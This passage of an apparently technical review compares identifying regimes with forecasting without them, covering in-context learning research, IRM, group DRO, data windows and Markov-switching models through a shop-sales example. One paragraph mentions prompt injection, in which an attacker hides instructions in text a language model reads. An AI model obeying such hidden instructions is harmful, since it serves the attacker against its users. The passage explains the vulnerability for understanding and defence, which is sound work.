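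Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents built this way. Both transformers and LSTMs learned from examples in the prompt, and more or longer examples improved their accuracy. The hidden concepts in the training data were crucial. Larger networks learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, a result the theory doesn't cover because it considers only the data.

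The theory assumes perfect pre-training and an unlimited number of examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) remove both assumptions in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They prove that the number of examples needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the accuracy and confidence required, provided the tasks are distinguishable and none is too rare in the pre-training data.

Wies and colleagues' proof treats clear and unclear cases separately. If one label has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, a small error about the task won't change the model's choice. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the error might change it, but choosing the less likely label raises the chance of a mistake only from 49% to 51%. In both cases the prompt changes the weights of tasks the model has already learned. They conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning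 it".

This conclusion depends heavily on both papers' assumption that the pre-training mixture included the task in the prompt. If the model already has a predictor for every task it could face, it needs the prompt for little except identifying the right one. The theory shows that identification would be enough for in-context learning under these conditions, but only experiments could show whether language models do anything more.

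### Recognising a task or learning it

Early experiments seemed to support identification. Min and colleagues found that replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy. If the model had been learning the task from the examples, its accuracy should have dropped sharply.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, showed that this was only part of the picture. They distinguish task recognition, in which the model recognises a familiar task and uses what it already knows, from task learning, in which it learns a new relation between inputs and labels from the examples. They used three kinds of prompt to separate the two:

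- The first gives the correct labels, so the model can use both abilities. A film review might have the label "positive".
- The second gives random labels from the right set. A glowing review might have the label "negative", so the examples reveal what the task is but not how to do it.
- The third removes any description of the task and replaces the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. A positive review might have the label "1" in one prompt and "0" in the next, so the model has to learn the relation from the examples.

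Pan and colleagues tested three families of language models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even the smallest models beat chance, and the smallest GPT-3 model did so by about 10 percentage points with eight examples. Larger models and more examples hardly improved accuracy further. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did poorly, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well with arbitrary symbols as with the correct labels. The largest LLaMA model didn't catch up, and progress was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

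These models date from 2020 to 2023 and are much weaker than current ones, so the sizes at which task learning appeared matter less than the difference in how the two abilities behaved. Pan and colleagues add that task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. A model may have learned the general pattern of "two arbitrary symbols for two opposite sentiments" in pre-training, in which case it only has to work out which symbol stands for which sentiment.

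This line can be blurred, as in the shop example. If the manager recognises last month's promotion and reuses its average, she is identifying a regime. If she estimates a new promotion's average from its first four days, she is learning to predict within one. But if she treats every possible average as a separate regime, she is also identifying a regime when she makes that estimate, from an unlimited number of candidates. The binary sequences of Genewein and colleagues also have unlimited candidates, because the probability of a 1 can take any value after a switch.

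Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish "skill recognition", in which a model selects a data-generating process familiar from pre-training, from "skill learning", in which it learns a new one. Their review shows that supporters of the two accounts had mostly studied different systems. The work on recognition relied on theory or artificial language, while most of the work on learning used transformers with fewer than six layers, trained from scratch on problems such as fitting a line. Neither kind of evidence reveals much about how far a large language model relies on each process.

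The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both during pre-training and found that they competed, and that models were worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger. Two small models, combined according to the two abilities, outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights. This counts against the view that a single network is always best for both.

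### Memorising and generalising predictors

According to the mixture argument, a network will become the best predictor for the sources in its training data. With a limited number of sources, that predictor only chooses among them. Yet networks sometimes learn to handle sources that were not in their training data. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain when this happens by comparing networks with two Bayesian predictors.

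The memorising predictor assumes that the data come from one of the tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor assumes that they could come from any task in the wider distribution those tasks were drawn from. Suppose a network is trained on three promotions, with true averages of 132, 141 and 147 units, and is then given data from the new promotion in the partial-pooling example, which averages 160 units over its first four days. The generalising predictor uses partial pooling and again forecasts 150, while the memorising predictor gives most of its weight to the promotion with an average of 147 and forecasts 145. If sales still average 160 after 36 days, the generalising forecast rises to 158, but the memorising forecast rises only to 147. If the promotion is one of the three, however, the memorising predictor will do better on average, because it has fewer possibilities to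 rule out.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of problem:

- In the first, the transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. The memorising predictor weighs the urns used in training. The generalising predictor uses the counts so far and adds one to each. If there are eight kinds of ball and six of the first ten are red, it gives red a probability of 7/18, or 39%.
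- In the second, the transformer sees pairs of inputs and outputs from a noisy linear equation and predicts the output for a new input. The memorising predictor weighs the equations used in training, while the generalising predictor fits a new one.
- In the third, it sees a series of items with labels, followed by a noisy copy of one item, and has to give that item's label. It can recall the label from training or find it in the series.

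They varied the number of different tasks in training and the number of training steps, and measured how close each transformer's predictions were to those of the two predictors. The transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. For numbers in between, they generalised at first, but with further training they began to memorise and lost much of their ability to handle new tasks.

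Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task, so it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. They assume that training starts with a preference for simple solutions and gradually gives more weight to those that fit better. The log odds in favour of memorising are then

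γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence builds up in training. The transformer's prediction is an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds.

The network switches to memorising when the two terms are equal. If α is 0.5, γ × ΔL is 1 and ΔK is 100, it switches after 100², or 10,000, steps. If more varied training doubles the complexity penalty and halves the difference in loss, it switches after 400², or 160,000, steps. With enough variety, the two predictors become so similar that the network may not switch within any practical amount of training.

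Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants in the formula, including one that sets how strongly complexity counts, to part of the runs in each setup. The formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on the linear equations and agreed with 92% of their classifications. The time until the change also rose more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as predicted, although the last two measured times deviated from the predicted curve. Wider networks memorised more, which suggests they have a weaker bias towards simplicity.

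The formula predicts what a network does more convincingly than it explains why. Nobody can calculate the true complexity of a predictor, so Wurgaft and colleagues used the compressed size of its code and data, and they had to assume how this relates to complexity for a transformer. They also chose problems in which two predictors explain nearly all of the network's behaviour, whereas a language model probably has many more strategies available. They fitted the formula only to sequences from tasks in the training set.

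For someone building a forecaster, the variety of regimes in training matters as much as the amount of data. More training on the same few promotions could make the manager's network better at recognising those promotions but worse at estimating a new one. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing new probabilities for every training sequence, so their networks had no short list to memorise.

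### Finding the two jobs inside a network

Critics of using a single network object that its regime estimate is hidden. With Hamilton's filter, the manager can see that the probability of a promotion is 84%, and she can change it to 100% if the supplier calls to confirm it. A network may give her only a forecast of 134 units.

She can partly answer this objection by testing the network. If she gives it 20 days of made-up sales that clearly come from a promotion, a network with the right figures should forecast about 138 units for the next day, which allows for a 5% chance that the promotion ends overnight. If it forecasts 125, she knows that the error didn't come from failing to notice that the promotion had started. Such tests are harder when nobody knows what typical data from each regime look like.

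Researchers have also looked for the two jobs inside language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the model's internal state for the current token. The final state determines the probability of each next token. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) scored every head in several models of 3 to 34 billion weights on two measures. The first is how strongly the head pushes the state towards the task's labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The second is how much of that push favours the correct label over the others. They call the heads that score highest on the first measure task-recognition heads, and those that score highest on the second task-learning heads.

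The two groups of heads overlapped little. Recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, and learning heads attended more to the new input. The recognition heads were also largely the same across tasks, while the learning heads varied.

Yang and colleagues then switched off the top 3% of each kind of head in a model with 8 billion weights, using prompts with eight examples. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels for the task fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%. The model still usually gave a valid label but chose the wrong one more often.

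In a further test, Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no relation to learn. Switching off the learning heads then made almost no difference, but switching off the recognition heads was still very harmful. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, the original recognition heads mattered much less, while the learning heads mattered as much as before.

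They could also restore recognition by recording the recognition heads' output on prompts with examples and adding it to the model's internal state on prompts without any. This raised accuracy to about the level that examples would have given. The learning heads' output helped less on these classification tasks, but it worked better when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of answers to recognise.

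*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also links learning from examples to activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal state. It proposes a single Bayesian account of both, in which a large model's output depends on its inferences about hidden concepts. If that account is right, steering could do for a language model what the supplier's call does for the manager's filter.

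The evidence from attention heads only partly answers the objection. Yang and colleagues use "task recognition" to mean recognizing the possible labels, which is less than identifying the regime. If "cat" and "dog" swap meanings, the possible labels stay the same, so the recognition heads would detect no change and the learning heads would have to handle it. The experiments also don't recover a probability for each regime to compare with how often that regime turns out to be active.

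Repairing the network is harder than inspecting it. Adding the recorded output of some attention heads can move a model towards a task, but this is much less precise than changing a probability from 84% to 100%. If the network has learned the wrong average for promotions, the manager has to retrain it and keep ordinary days in the training data to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

A network that infers the regime from its input is also a security risk, because someone who controls part of that input can mislead it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the mechanism behind in-context learning is plausibly what makes language models vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Unlike a separate identification step, which could ignore untrusted parts of the input, a single network has to learn which parts to trust.

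## The case for predicting without identifying the regime

Identifying the regime is of little use if it happens too late. The cumulative-sum detector takes about three days to detect a promotion, so if promotions lasted only two days, most would end before the alarm. Supporters of the fourth view say the manager should then stop trying to identify the regime and look for a forecast that works reasonably well in every regime.

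The simplest way to forecast without identifying the regime is to use a pooled predictor, which learns from all the data without regime labels. In the shop example, this predictor forecasts 120 units every day. Researchers have tried to improve on pooling by looking for relations that hold in every regime, training for the worst regime, and discounting old data.

### Relations that hold in every regime

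Suppose the manager wants to predict whether tomorrow will be busy or quiet, which are equally likely. The weather forecast predicts this correctly 75% of the time in both regimes. The number of phone enquiries predicts it correctly 90% of the time in the ordinary regime and 80% of the time during promotions. A pooled predictor will use the phone enquiries whenever the two disagree, and will be right 85% of the time. But if a faulty product later makes people call for refunds, many calls may mean a quiet day. If the phone enquiries are then right only 10% of the time, the predictor will also be right only 10% of the time.

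*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a method, IRM, meant to prefer the weather in such cases. It divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which selects or transforms the inputs, and a classifier w, which turns the result into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in training regime e, the objective is

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in every regime e

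The weather meets this condition, but phone enquiries do not. Many calls mean a 90% chance of a busy day in one regime and 80% in the other, so no single classifier gives the right probability in both. Checking the condition exactly requires searching separately for the best classifier in each regime, so practical versions instead add a penalty that grows when a small change to w would lower the loss in any one regime.

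*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) summarises the method's guarantee for linear models. If the training regimes and the process that generates the data meet certain conditions, a solution found in the training regimes also holds in all other regimes.

This protection lowers the manager's accuracy in the two known regimes from 85% to 75%. There may also be no stable relation to find. If she has only her sales figures, the best forecast is 100 in one regime and 140 in the other, so no single number satisfies the condition. She would need another input, such as the shelf price, and demand at a given price would have to be the same in both regimes.

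### Training for the worst regime

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) accepts that no predictor may be best everywhere, and chooses the one whose worst regime is least bad:

minimise max_g R_g

where R_g is the average loss in regime g. The usual training algorithm gives each regime a weight q_g. At each step it multiplies q_g by exp(η × loss in regime g), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the predictor to lower the weighted loss. Regimes with high losses therefore get more and more of the training effort.

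If promotions ran on only 10% of the shop's days, the pooled forecast of 104 units would add 16 to the squared error on ordinary days and 1,296 on promotion days, or 144 on average. Group DRO would forecast 120, which adds 400 in both regimes. This cuts the worst-case added error by more than two thirds but almost triples the average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a large forecast error on a promotion day would cost the shop.

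Group DRO can also pull the forecast toward a regime because that regime is harder to predict. If the standard deviation were 40 on promotion days and stayed at 20 on ordinary days, group DRO would forecast 135 units, however rare promotions were. Most of the loss on promotion days would then be noise that no forecast can remove, but the objective counts it the same as loss that a better forecast would avoid.

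Large neural networks pose a different problem. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) point out that a network large enough to fit its training data perfectly has almost no loss in any training group, so group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's loss, has little left to reduce. The network can still do badly on new cases from some groups. When they used a stronger penalty on large weights or stopped training early, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

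### Forgetting old data

A manager who always forecasts the average of the last few days will adapt to any lasting change without noticing it. The difficulty is choosing how many days to use. A long window may include data from another regime, which biases the forecast, while a short window makes the forecast more sensitive to random variation.

Suppose average demand changed by Δ units n days ago, and daily demand has a standard deviation of σ. A window of w days, with w greater than n, contains w − n days from before the change, so the forecast is off by Δ × (w − n)/w on average. Chance variation in the window adds a variance of σ²/w. The extra expected squared error is therefore

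Δ² × ((w − n)/w)² + σ²/w

A window shorter than n has only the second term, which falls as the window grows. The best window is

w = n / (1 − σ²/(2nΔ²))

which is always longer than n. As with Boot and Pick's weights, a little data from the other regime improves the forecast. If σ² is at least 2nΔ², the change is so small or so recent that the manager should keep all her data.

The next table gives the extra squared error if the shop's average rose for good four days ago.

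| Window | Rise of 40 units | Rise of 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 200 | 200 |
| 4 days | 100 | 100 |
| 5 days | 144 | 84 |
| 8 days | 450 | 75 |
| 30 days | 1,215 | 88 |

After the large rise, she should use only the four new days. After the small rise, she should use eight days, although half of them are out of date. In that case, even a 30-day window is better than the four new days alone.

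To choose the window length well, she would have to know when the change happened and how big it was, so she would again face the problem of detecting it. A fixed window avoids this problem. For the shop's two regimes, the best fixed window is five days, with an average squared error of 631, compared with 800 for the pooled forecast and 622 for soft weighting based on a single day's sales.

Exponential weights do better than a fixed window by letting old data fade gradually. The update is

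new forecast = (1 − a) × old forecast + a × today's sales

With a = 0.3, the squared error falls to 598. The manager needs only a value for a, which she can choose by trying several on her records. She doesn't need demand curves, a switching rate or a list of regimes. Hamilton's filter gets the error below 575, but only if she has all three and they are correct. Her forecast also has to adjust anew to each promotion. If the forecast is 100 when a promotion begins, it will be 28 units too low on average after one day of promotion sales and still 14 too low after three.

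Age isn't always the best guide to which data to forget. Awasthi and colleagues prove a limit on a predictor's loss in a new period when it learns from weighted data from earlier ones. Apart from the weighted training loss and a term for the complexity of the predictors, the limit depends on two quantities:

- The first is the distance between each old period and the new one, multiplied by the weight on that period. The distance is the largest amount by which any predictor of the chosen kind would do worse in the new period.
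- The second shrinks as the effective sample size, 1/Σq², grows, where each q is the weight on one observation. A five-day window has an effective size of 5, and exponential weights with a = 0.3 have one of about 5.7.

The manager may therefore want to give last December more weight than last month. But estimating these distances requires some outcomes from the new period. A method that searches the past for similar periods is also close to identifying the regime.

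### Training without regime labels

IRM and group DRO don't need the active regime as an input when they make a forecast, but they do need regime labels in training, because both compare losses between regimes. The manager would have to know which of her past days had promotions. This is easier than knowing today's regime, since she can ask the supplier for the old dates or infer them from later sales. But if her labels come from a model such as Hamilton's, she still has to identify regimes, though in the training data rather than at forecast time.

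In *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025) note that time series usually have no regime labels. They add that methods like IRM assume the inputs fully determine the outcome, whereas past data seldom determine the future. Their system looks for stable patterns in related series, such as the weather, without dividing the past into regimes.

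In training, the system joins the past values of a related series to the future ones and cuts the result into overlapping slices. For 30 past days and a seven-day forecast, there are 31 slices of seven days each. The system learns a weight for each slice, drops those with below-average weights, and adds up the rest to form a new input. Part of this input lies in the future, so one model first has to predict it. A second step uses that prediction and the past outcomes to make the final forecast. The system also rescales each series beforehand to remove changes in its average and spread.

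Zhao and colleagues report better forecasts across several datasets and types of model, but their evidence that a pattern is stable is indirect. Training rewards a slice for reducing the average error, so a pattern that works in a common regime and fails in a rare one could still receive a high weight. IRM would compare the two regimes and might reject the pattern.

### Comparisons with pooled training

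*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets for testing predictors on regimes left out of training. Results from earlier papers were hard to compare because the papers used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing the final model. With these differences removed, carefully implemented pooled training did as well as the best specialised methods.

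Later results with DomainBed were similar. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists average accuracies of 63.3% for pooled training, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for group DRO across five image datasets. IRM did slightly better than pooled training on two of the five. The paper warns that averages can be misleading, and they are an especially poor test of group DRO, which deliberately gives up average performance. But each dataset had only four or six regimes, too few to measure much else.

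IRM has also failed on the kind of problem it was designed for. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) includes a test regime in which a cue that helped in training apparently points the other way. Accuracy there was 21.1% for pooled training, 21.5% for IRM and 21.2% for group DRO. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, so the data contained a more stable relation that IRM and group DRO did not learn.

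*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains why pooled training is so hard to beat on image benchmarks. A photograph of a dog and a sketch of a dog look different, but "dog" is the right answer for both. If one classifier is best in every regime, knowing the regime can't improve its predictions, and pooled training will find that classifier given enough data and a flexible enough model. The paper also cites Teterwak and colleagues (2025), who found that a better-tuned version of pooled training outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed.

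Pooling the regimes raises the error rate when the right answer depends on the regime. Suppose two equally common regimes swap the labels "cat" and "dog", and the best classifier for each is right 80% of the time. A pooled classifier can only guess, so its error rate is 50% instead of 20%. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, pooling raises the error rate by at least γε/2. Here γ is the smallest gap in probability between the best answer and the next best when the classifier has information about the regime, and ε is the probability that two random draws of this information lead to different answers for the same input. In the example, γ is 0.6 and ε is 0.5, so the lower bound is 15 percentage points, and the actual increase is 30.

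Zhu and colleagues tested this on sentences that different people had rated for sentiment on a five-point scale. Each rater counted as a regime, and raters often disagreed about the same sentence. Pooled training and group DRO both reached 49.1% accuracy, and IRM reached 48.1%. When the model also received facts about the rater, such as age and the region where they grew up, accuracy rose to 90.5%. That gain is surprisingly large for a few such facts, and another method that used them reached only 54.2%, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation.

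A second test used Amazon reviews by people not in the training data. Pooled training predicted 72.2% of star ratings correctly, and adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised this only to 73.4%. In earlier results with a different network, pooled training reached 72.0%, IRM 70.3% and group DRO 70.0%. Group DRO is designed to protect the worst-served groups, but it also trailed pooled training at the tenth percentile of reviewers, by 53.3% to 54.2%.

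On this evidence, the manager has little reason to choose IRM or group DRO over pooled training. They seldom help when one predictor suits every regime. When the regimes need different answers, they share pooled training's main limitation of giving the same answer to the same input in every regime.

### The compromise in pooled training

A pooled predictor can do badly in some regimes while its overall results look good. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Model Ranking*, using 31,213 retail sales series, each 89 days long. Their regimes are types of series rather than periods of time. Some products sell steadily, while others have many days without sales, occasional bursts or very variable demand.

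One model, made of many small decision trees and trained on squared error, forecast total sales 3.5% too high. It overestimated sales of steady products by 2.2% and of the most variable products by 26.2%. The model uses the same parameters for all products, so its forecasts are a compromise between those that would suit each type. The overall error is much smaller than 26.2% because the most variable products make up a small share of sales.

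To measure the imbalance, Nie and colleagues subtracted the overall bias from each regime's bias, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. They then compared a pooled model with separate models for each regime. As a control, they trained separate models on random groups of the same sizes.

| Training objective and measure | Pooled | Random groups | Separate regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
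| Squared error: imbalance | 0.243 | 0.260 | 0.041 |
| Squared error: error on new data | 11.9 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| Absolute error: imbalance | 0.675 | 0.658 | 0.899 |
| Absolute error: squared error on new data | 12.1 | 12.0 | 11.5 |

For models trained on squared error, splitting by regime removed most of the imbalance but random splitting didn't, so the benefit came from the regimes and not from having several models. Larger pooled models didn't solve the problem either. Nie and colleagues tried up to 1,600 trees of various depths, and the imbalance never fell below 0.116, compared with 0.046 or less for the smallest separate models.

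Splitting by regime made the imbalance worse for models trained on absolute error, because these models forecast the median instead of the average. If a product sells nothing on nine days out of ten and 100 units on the tenth, its average is 10 but its median is 0. A separate model for such products predicts the median more accurately, so it misses more of the total. Identifying the regime therefore doesn't help a manager who needs the average when the model is trained to predict the median.

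The results were similar on Walmart sales data, where separate models reduced the imbalance from 0.422 to 0.036. With a neural network instead of trees, the imbalance fell only from 0.473 to 0.400, although the forecasts became more accurate.

This is good evidence that pooling reduces accuracy, but weaker evidence that identifying regimes helps when they change over time. Nie and colleagues could calculate each product's regime from its past sales, and they deliberately used data without trends or breaks. A manager who can't tell whether a promotion is on doesn't have that advantage. Even with regimes this easy to identify, separate models lowered the squared error by only 7%. The limit on larger pooled models' performance may also be specific to their inputs and training, since a flexible enough model that receives the regime as an input can in principle learn a different forecast for each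 regime.

### When more data makes the forecast worse

Pooling data while ignoring the regime can fail even when data is plentiful. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) show when this happens in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*. They analyse ridge regression, which fits a linear relation but penalises large coefficients, in a case where the relation changes after training.

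Let β be the vector of true coefficients in training and β̃ the vector afterwards. With no data, ridge regression sets every coefficient to zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the expected squared error, apart from noise, is then ‖β̃‖². With unlimited data, it learns β exactly and its error is ‖β − β̃‖². Data therefore help only if ‖β − β̃‖² is less than ‖β̃‖², which simplifies to

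κ cos θ > ½

where κ is the length of β̃ divided by the length of β, and θ is the angle between them. When the penalty is the best one for the training regime, the error moves steadily from one limit to the other as data accumulate. Below the threshold, every additional observation makes the forecast worse on average.

Suppose price is the only input, and each 1% price cut used to add 4 units to the shop's demand. If a 1% cut now adds 3 units, the old estimate is off by 1 unit per percent, while ignoring price is off by 3. If it now adds only 1.5, the old estimate is off by 2.5 and ignoring price is off by 1.5, so the manager would predict better without the price data.

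If some inputs vary more than others, the error can fall and then rise as the amount of training data grows. A model learns the effects of highly variable inputs first. If only the effects of the less variable inputs have changed, a model trained on a moderate amount of data learns mostly effects that still hold. With more data, it also learns the outdated effects, and its error rises.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers trained to infer a linear relation from examples in their input. More examples improved the transformers' answers when the final question followed a slightly different relation from the examples, but worsened them when the relation was very different. The result also held for simple image classifiers when most of the features no longer predicted the label.

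Data from the wrong regime can be worse than none, which counts against pooling data across regimes but supports forgetting old data. The analysis covers a single change from one relation to another. A predictor trained on pooled data from both relations would learn something in between and avoid the worst errors in either.

### Where the view holds

Ignoring the regime adds little error when regimes share most of their structure. If promotions raised demand by only 10 units, a constant forecast of 105 would have a squared error of 425, and knowing the regime for certain would lower this only to 400. The image benchmarks are an extreme case, because the right answers are the same in every regime.

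Predicting without identifying the regime also adds little error when regimes are brief. Suppose the manager learned each day's regime for certain after closing time. If the chance of a switch each day were 5%, her squared error for tomorrow would be 476, far below the pooled forecast's 800. At 30%, regimes would last a little over three days on average, and her error would be 736. At 50%, it would be 800, because knowing today's regime would not help her predict tomorrow's.

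Finally, the inputs and earlier sales may contain no information about which regime is active. The probability of each regime given all the evidence is then its long-run frequency, so the correctly weighted forecast is the pooled one. The manager still has to choose between the forecast with the lowest average error and one that limits the damage on her worst days.

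## Which of the two parts limits performance

To find out whether identifying the regime or predicting within it limits her performance more, a forecaster can improve each one separately. First she is given the true regime, called the oracle regime, and measures how much her loss falls. Then she goes back to identifying the regime herself, improves her predictions within each regime, and measures again. The limiting part is the one whose improvement lowers the loss more.

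### The oracle-regime test

Suppose the shop manager runs Hamilton's filter with the right probabilities, but believes that demand on promotion days averages 150 units when it actually averages 140. The table gives her average squared error in predicting tomorrow's demand.

| Promotion average | Her own probabilities | Oracle regime |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (wrong) | 614 | 450 |
| 140 (right) | 575 | 400 |

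Knowing the regime would lower her error by 164 and correcting her promotion average by only 39, so identification limits her forecasts. If the average were off by more than about 19 units, correcting it would help more than knowing the regime. Doing both would lower the error by 214, slightly more than the sum of the two gains, because correcting the average helps more when she knows when to use it.

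The test is less reliable if the two parts learned together, because each part adapts to the other's mistakes. When the manager labelled her past days using the driver's uncertain hints, she estimated averages of 127 units for promotion days and 113 for ordinary days. If she forecasts with these estimates and more hints of the same quality, her average squared error is 715. If she then learns the true regime each morning but keeps her estimates, the error falls to 564. If she had also known the true regimes when she made the estimates, the error would be 400. The test would therefore measure a gain of 151 from better identification, although the full gain is 315.

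A single network that infers the regime from its input is harder still to test, because it has no obvious place to insert the true regime. A researcher can retrain the network with the regime as an extra input, but would then be comparing two different networks.

The oracle regime may also include information that nobody could have had at the time. Even if the manager had the right averages and knew today's regime for certain, her error for tomorrow would still be 476, because the regime may switch overnight. The next table breaks down the filter's squared error by source for forecasts made different lengths of time ahead.

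| Source of error | Tomorrow | A week ahead | 20 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily noise | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Switches after today | 76 | 308 | 394 |
| Doubt about today's regime | 99 | 28 | 2 |
| Total | 575 | 736 | 796 |

Her uncertainty about which regime is active today is the largest source of avoidable error in her forecast for tomorrow. It hardly affects her forecast for 20 days ahead, where her error is almost as high as the pooled predictor's 800.

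### Why regime models often disappoint economists

Regime-switching models often fit past exchange rates well but forecast new ones worse than a random walk, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is. Dacco and Satchell (1999), in *Why Do Regime-Switching Models Forecast So Badly?*, explained this with a simple model in which the exchange rate follows a different trend in each regime. They showed that misjudging the coming regime even slightly too often erases the advantage of knowing the correct model. They illustrated the result with the German mark–dollar exchange rate and conjectured that it holds more generally.

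As in the shop, hard selection beats the pooled forecast only if it seldom chooses the wrong regime. If the rarer regime is active on a share s of days, the share of wrong choices must be below s × (1 − s), or 4.75% for a regime that occurs 5% of the time. Always choosing the common regime is wrong 5% of the time, so the forecaster has to identify the regime more accurately than that before her model is useful.

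Soft weighting with correct probabilities never does worse than pooling, so the argument applies only to forecasters who commit to one regime or whose probabilities are wrong. Dacco and Satchell also concluded that mean squared error is a poor way to judge regime models. Such a model can help estimate the chance of a large loss even if it barely improves the forecast of the average.

Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, measured the sources of forecast error in regime models. They generated artificial data from models resembling Hamilton's model of American growth, with average growth of 1 in expansions and −1 in recessions. They then fitted a regime model and an ordinary linear model to the data and compared the models' forecasts for one to eight quarters ahead. Because they had generated the data, they knew the regime in every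 quarter and could divide the regime model's error into four components. Let y be growth in the quarter being forecast, and let E[y | information] be the best forecast of y given that information.

- Noise: y − E[y | all regimes up to that quarter]
- Future regimes: E[y | all regimes up to that quarter] − E[y | regimes up to now]
- Current regime: E[y | regimes up to now] − E[y | past data]
- Estimation: E[y | past data] − the forecast with estimated parameters

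The first three correspond to the rows of the manager's table. The fourth is the within-regime part, plus any error in the estimated switching probabilities.

Noise was the largest source of forecast error one quarter ahead. Further ahead, the largest source was failure to predict future regimes, which made up 40% to 65% of the error, depending on how far ahead the forecast was and on the settings. Bessec and Bouabdallah put the average contribution of this failure at 60%. Estimation errors accounted for 10% to 15% of the error, and uncertainty about the current regime for almost none.

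That last result depends on how easy the current regime was to recognise. In the simulations, the two regimes' averages were at least 2.8 standard deviations apart. In the shop example they are two standard deviations apart, and uncertainty about today's regime adds more to tomorrow's error than future switches do. If the simulated regimes had been as similar as the shop's, the third component would probably have been noticeable one quarter ahead.

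The regime model's advantage over the linear one was also small, even though a regime model had generated the data. It never exceeded 12% in average absolute error or 7% in root mean squared error, and it disappeared for forecasts further ahead. At one quarter ahead, the advantage in squared error was statistically significant in an average of 31% of the simulations under one test and 61% under another.

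The advantage is small partly because a linear model also tracks the regime to some extent. It forecasts from recent growth, which is high in expansions and low in recessions. The manager's exponential weights work the same way. They give a squared error of 598 without any list of regimes, and the filter improves on this by only 4%. A regime model may therefore do little better than a simple one even when future regimes account for a large share of the error, because neither can predict the switches. Boot and Pick's improved weights likewise lowered the squared error for American growth by only a few per cent.

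The decomposition goes back to Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, who also worked out how long knowledge of the regime stays useful. With two regimes that continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the difference between a regime's forecast probability and its long-run frequency shrinks at each step by the factor

ρ = p₁ + p₂ − 1

In Bessec and Bouabdallah's simulations ρ was 0.65 or 0.80, so 18% or 41% of the difference remained after four quarters. In the shop ρ is 0.9, and 66% remains after four days. If ρ is zero, each regime is independent of the last, and Krolzig proves that detecting the current regime does not help predict future ones.

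Krolzig also found that identifying a rare regime helps forecasts more than identifying a common one. Suppose expansions continue from one quarter to the next with probability 0.95 and recessions with probability 0.85, so the economy is in recession 25% of the time. Learning that the economy is expanding lowers the chance of a recession next quarter from 25% to 5%, while learning that it is in recession raises that chance to 85%, a change three times as large. A regime model may therefore look useless in a test period of mostly expansion. The model's specification also matters. Krolzig's forecasts of American output improved greatly after he added a third regime of high growth and modelled employment together with output.

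### A case where regime models forecast better

Regime models did better on interest rates. Ang and Bekaert (2002), in *Regime Switches in Interest Rates*, studied monthly rates in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom from 1972 to 1996, and held out the last 30 months to test the forecasts. Models with more than one regime forecast better than models with only one, and the best model always used several data series as well.

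Interest rate regimes differ in more than their averages. Earlier work found that low American rates move much like a random walk, whereas high rates tend to fall back. A forecaster who knows the regime can therefore judge how much of today's rate will last, while a single linear rule assumes the same average persistence in every regime. This may explain why using regimes helped more here than in simulations where only the average, and sometimes the amount of noise, changed.

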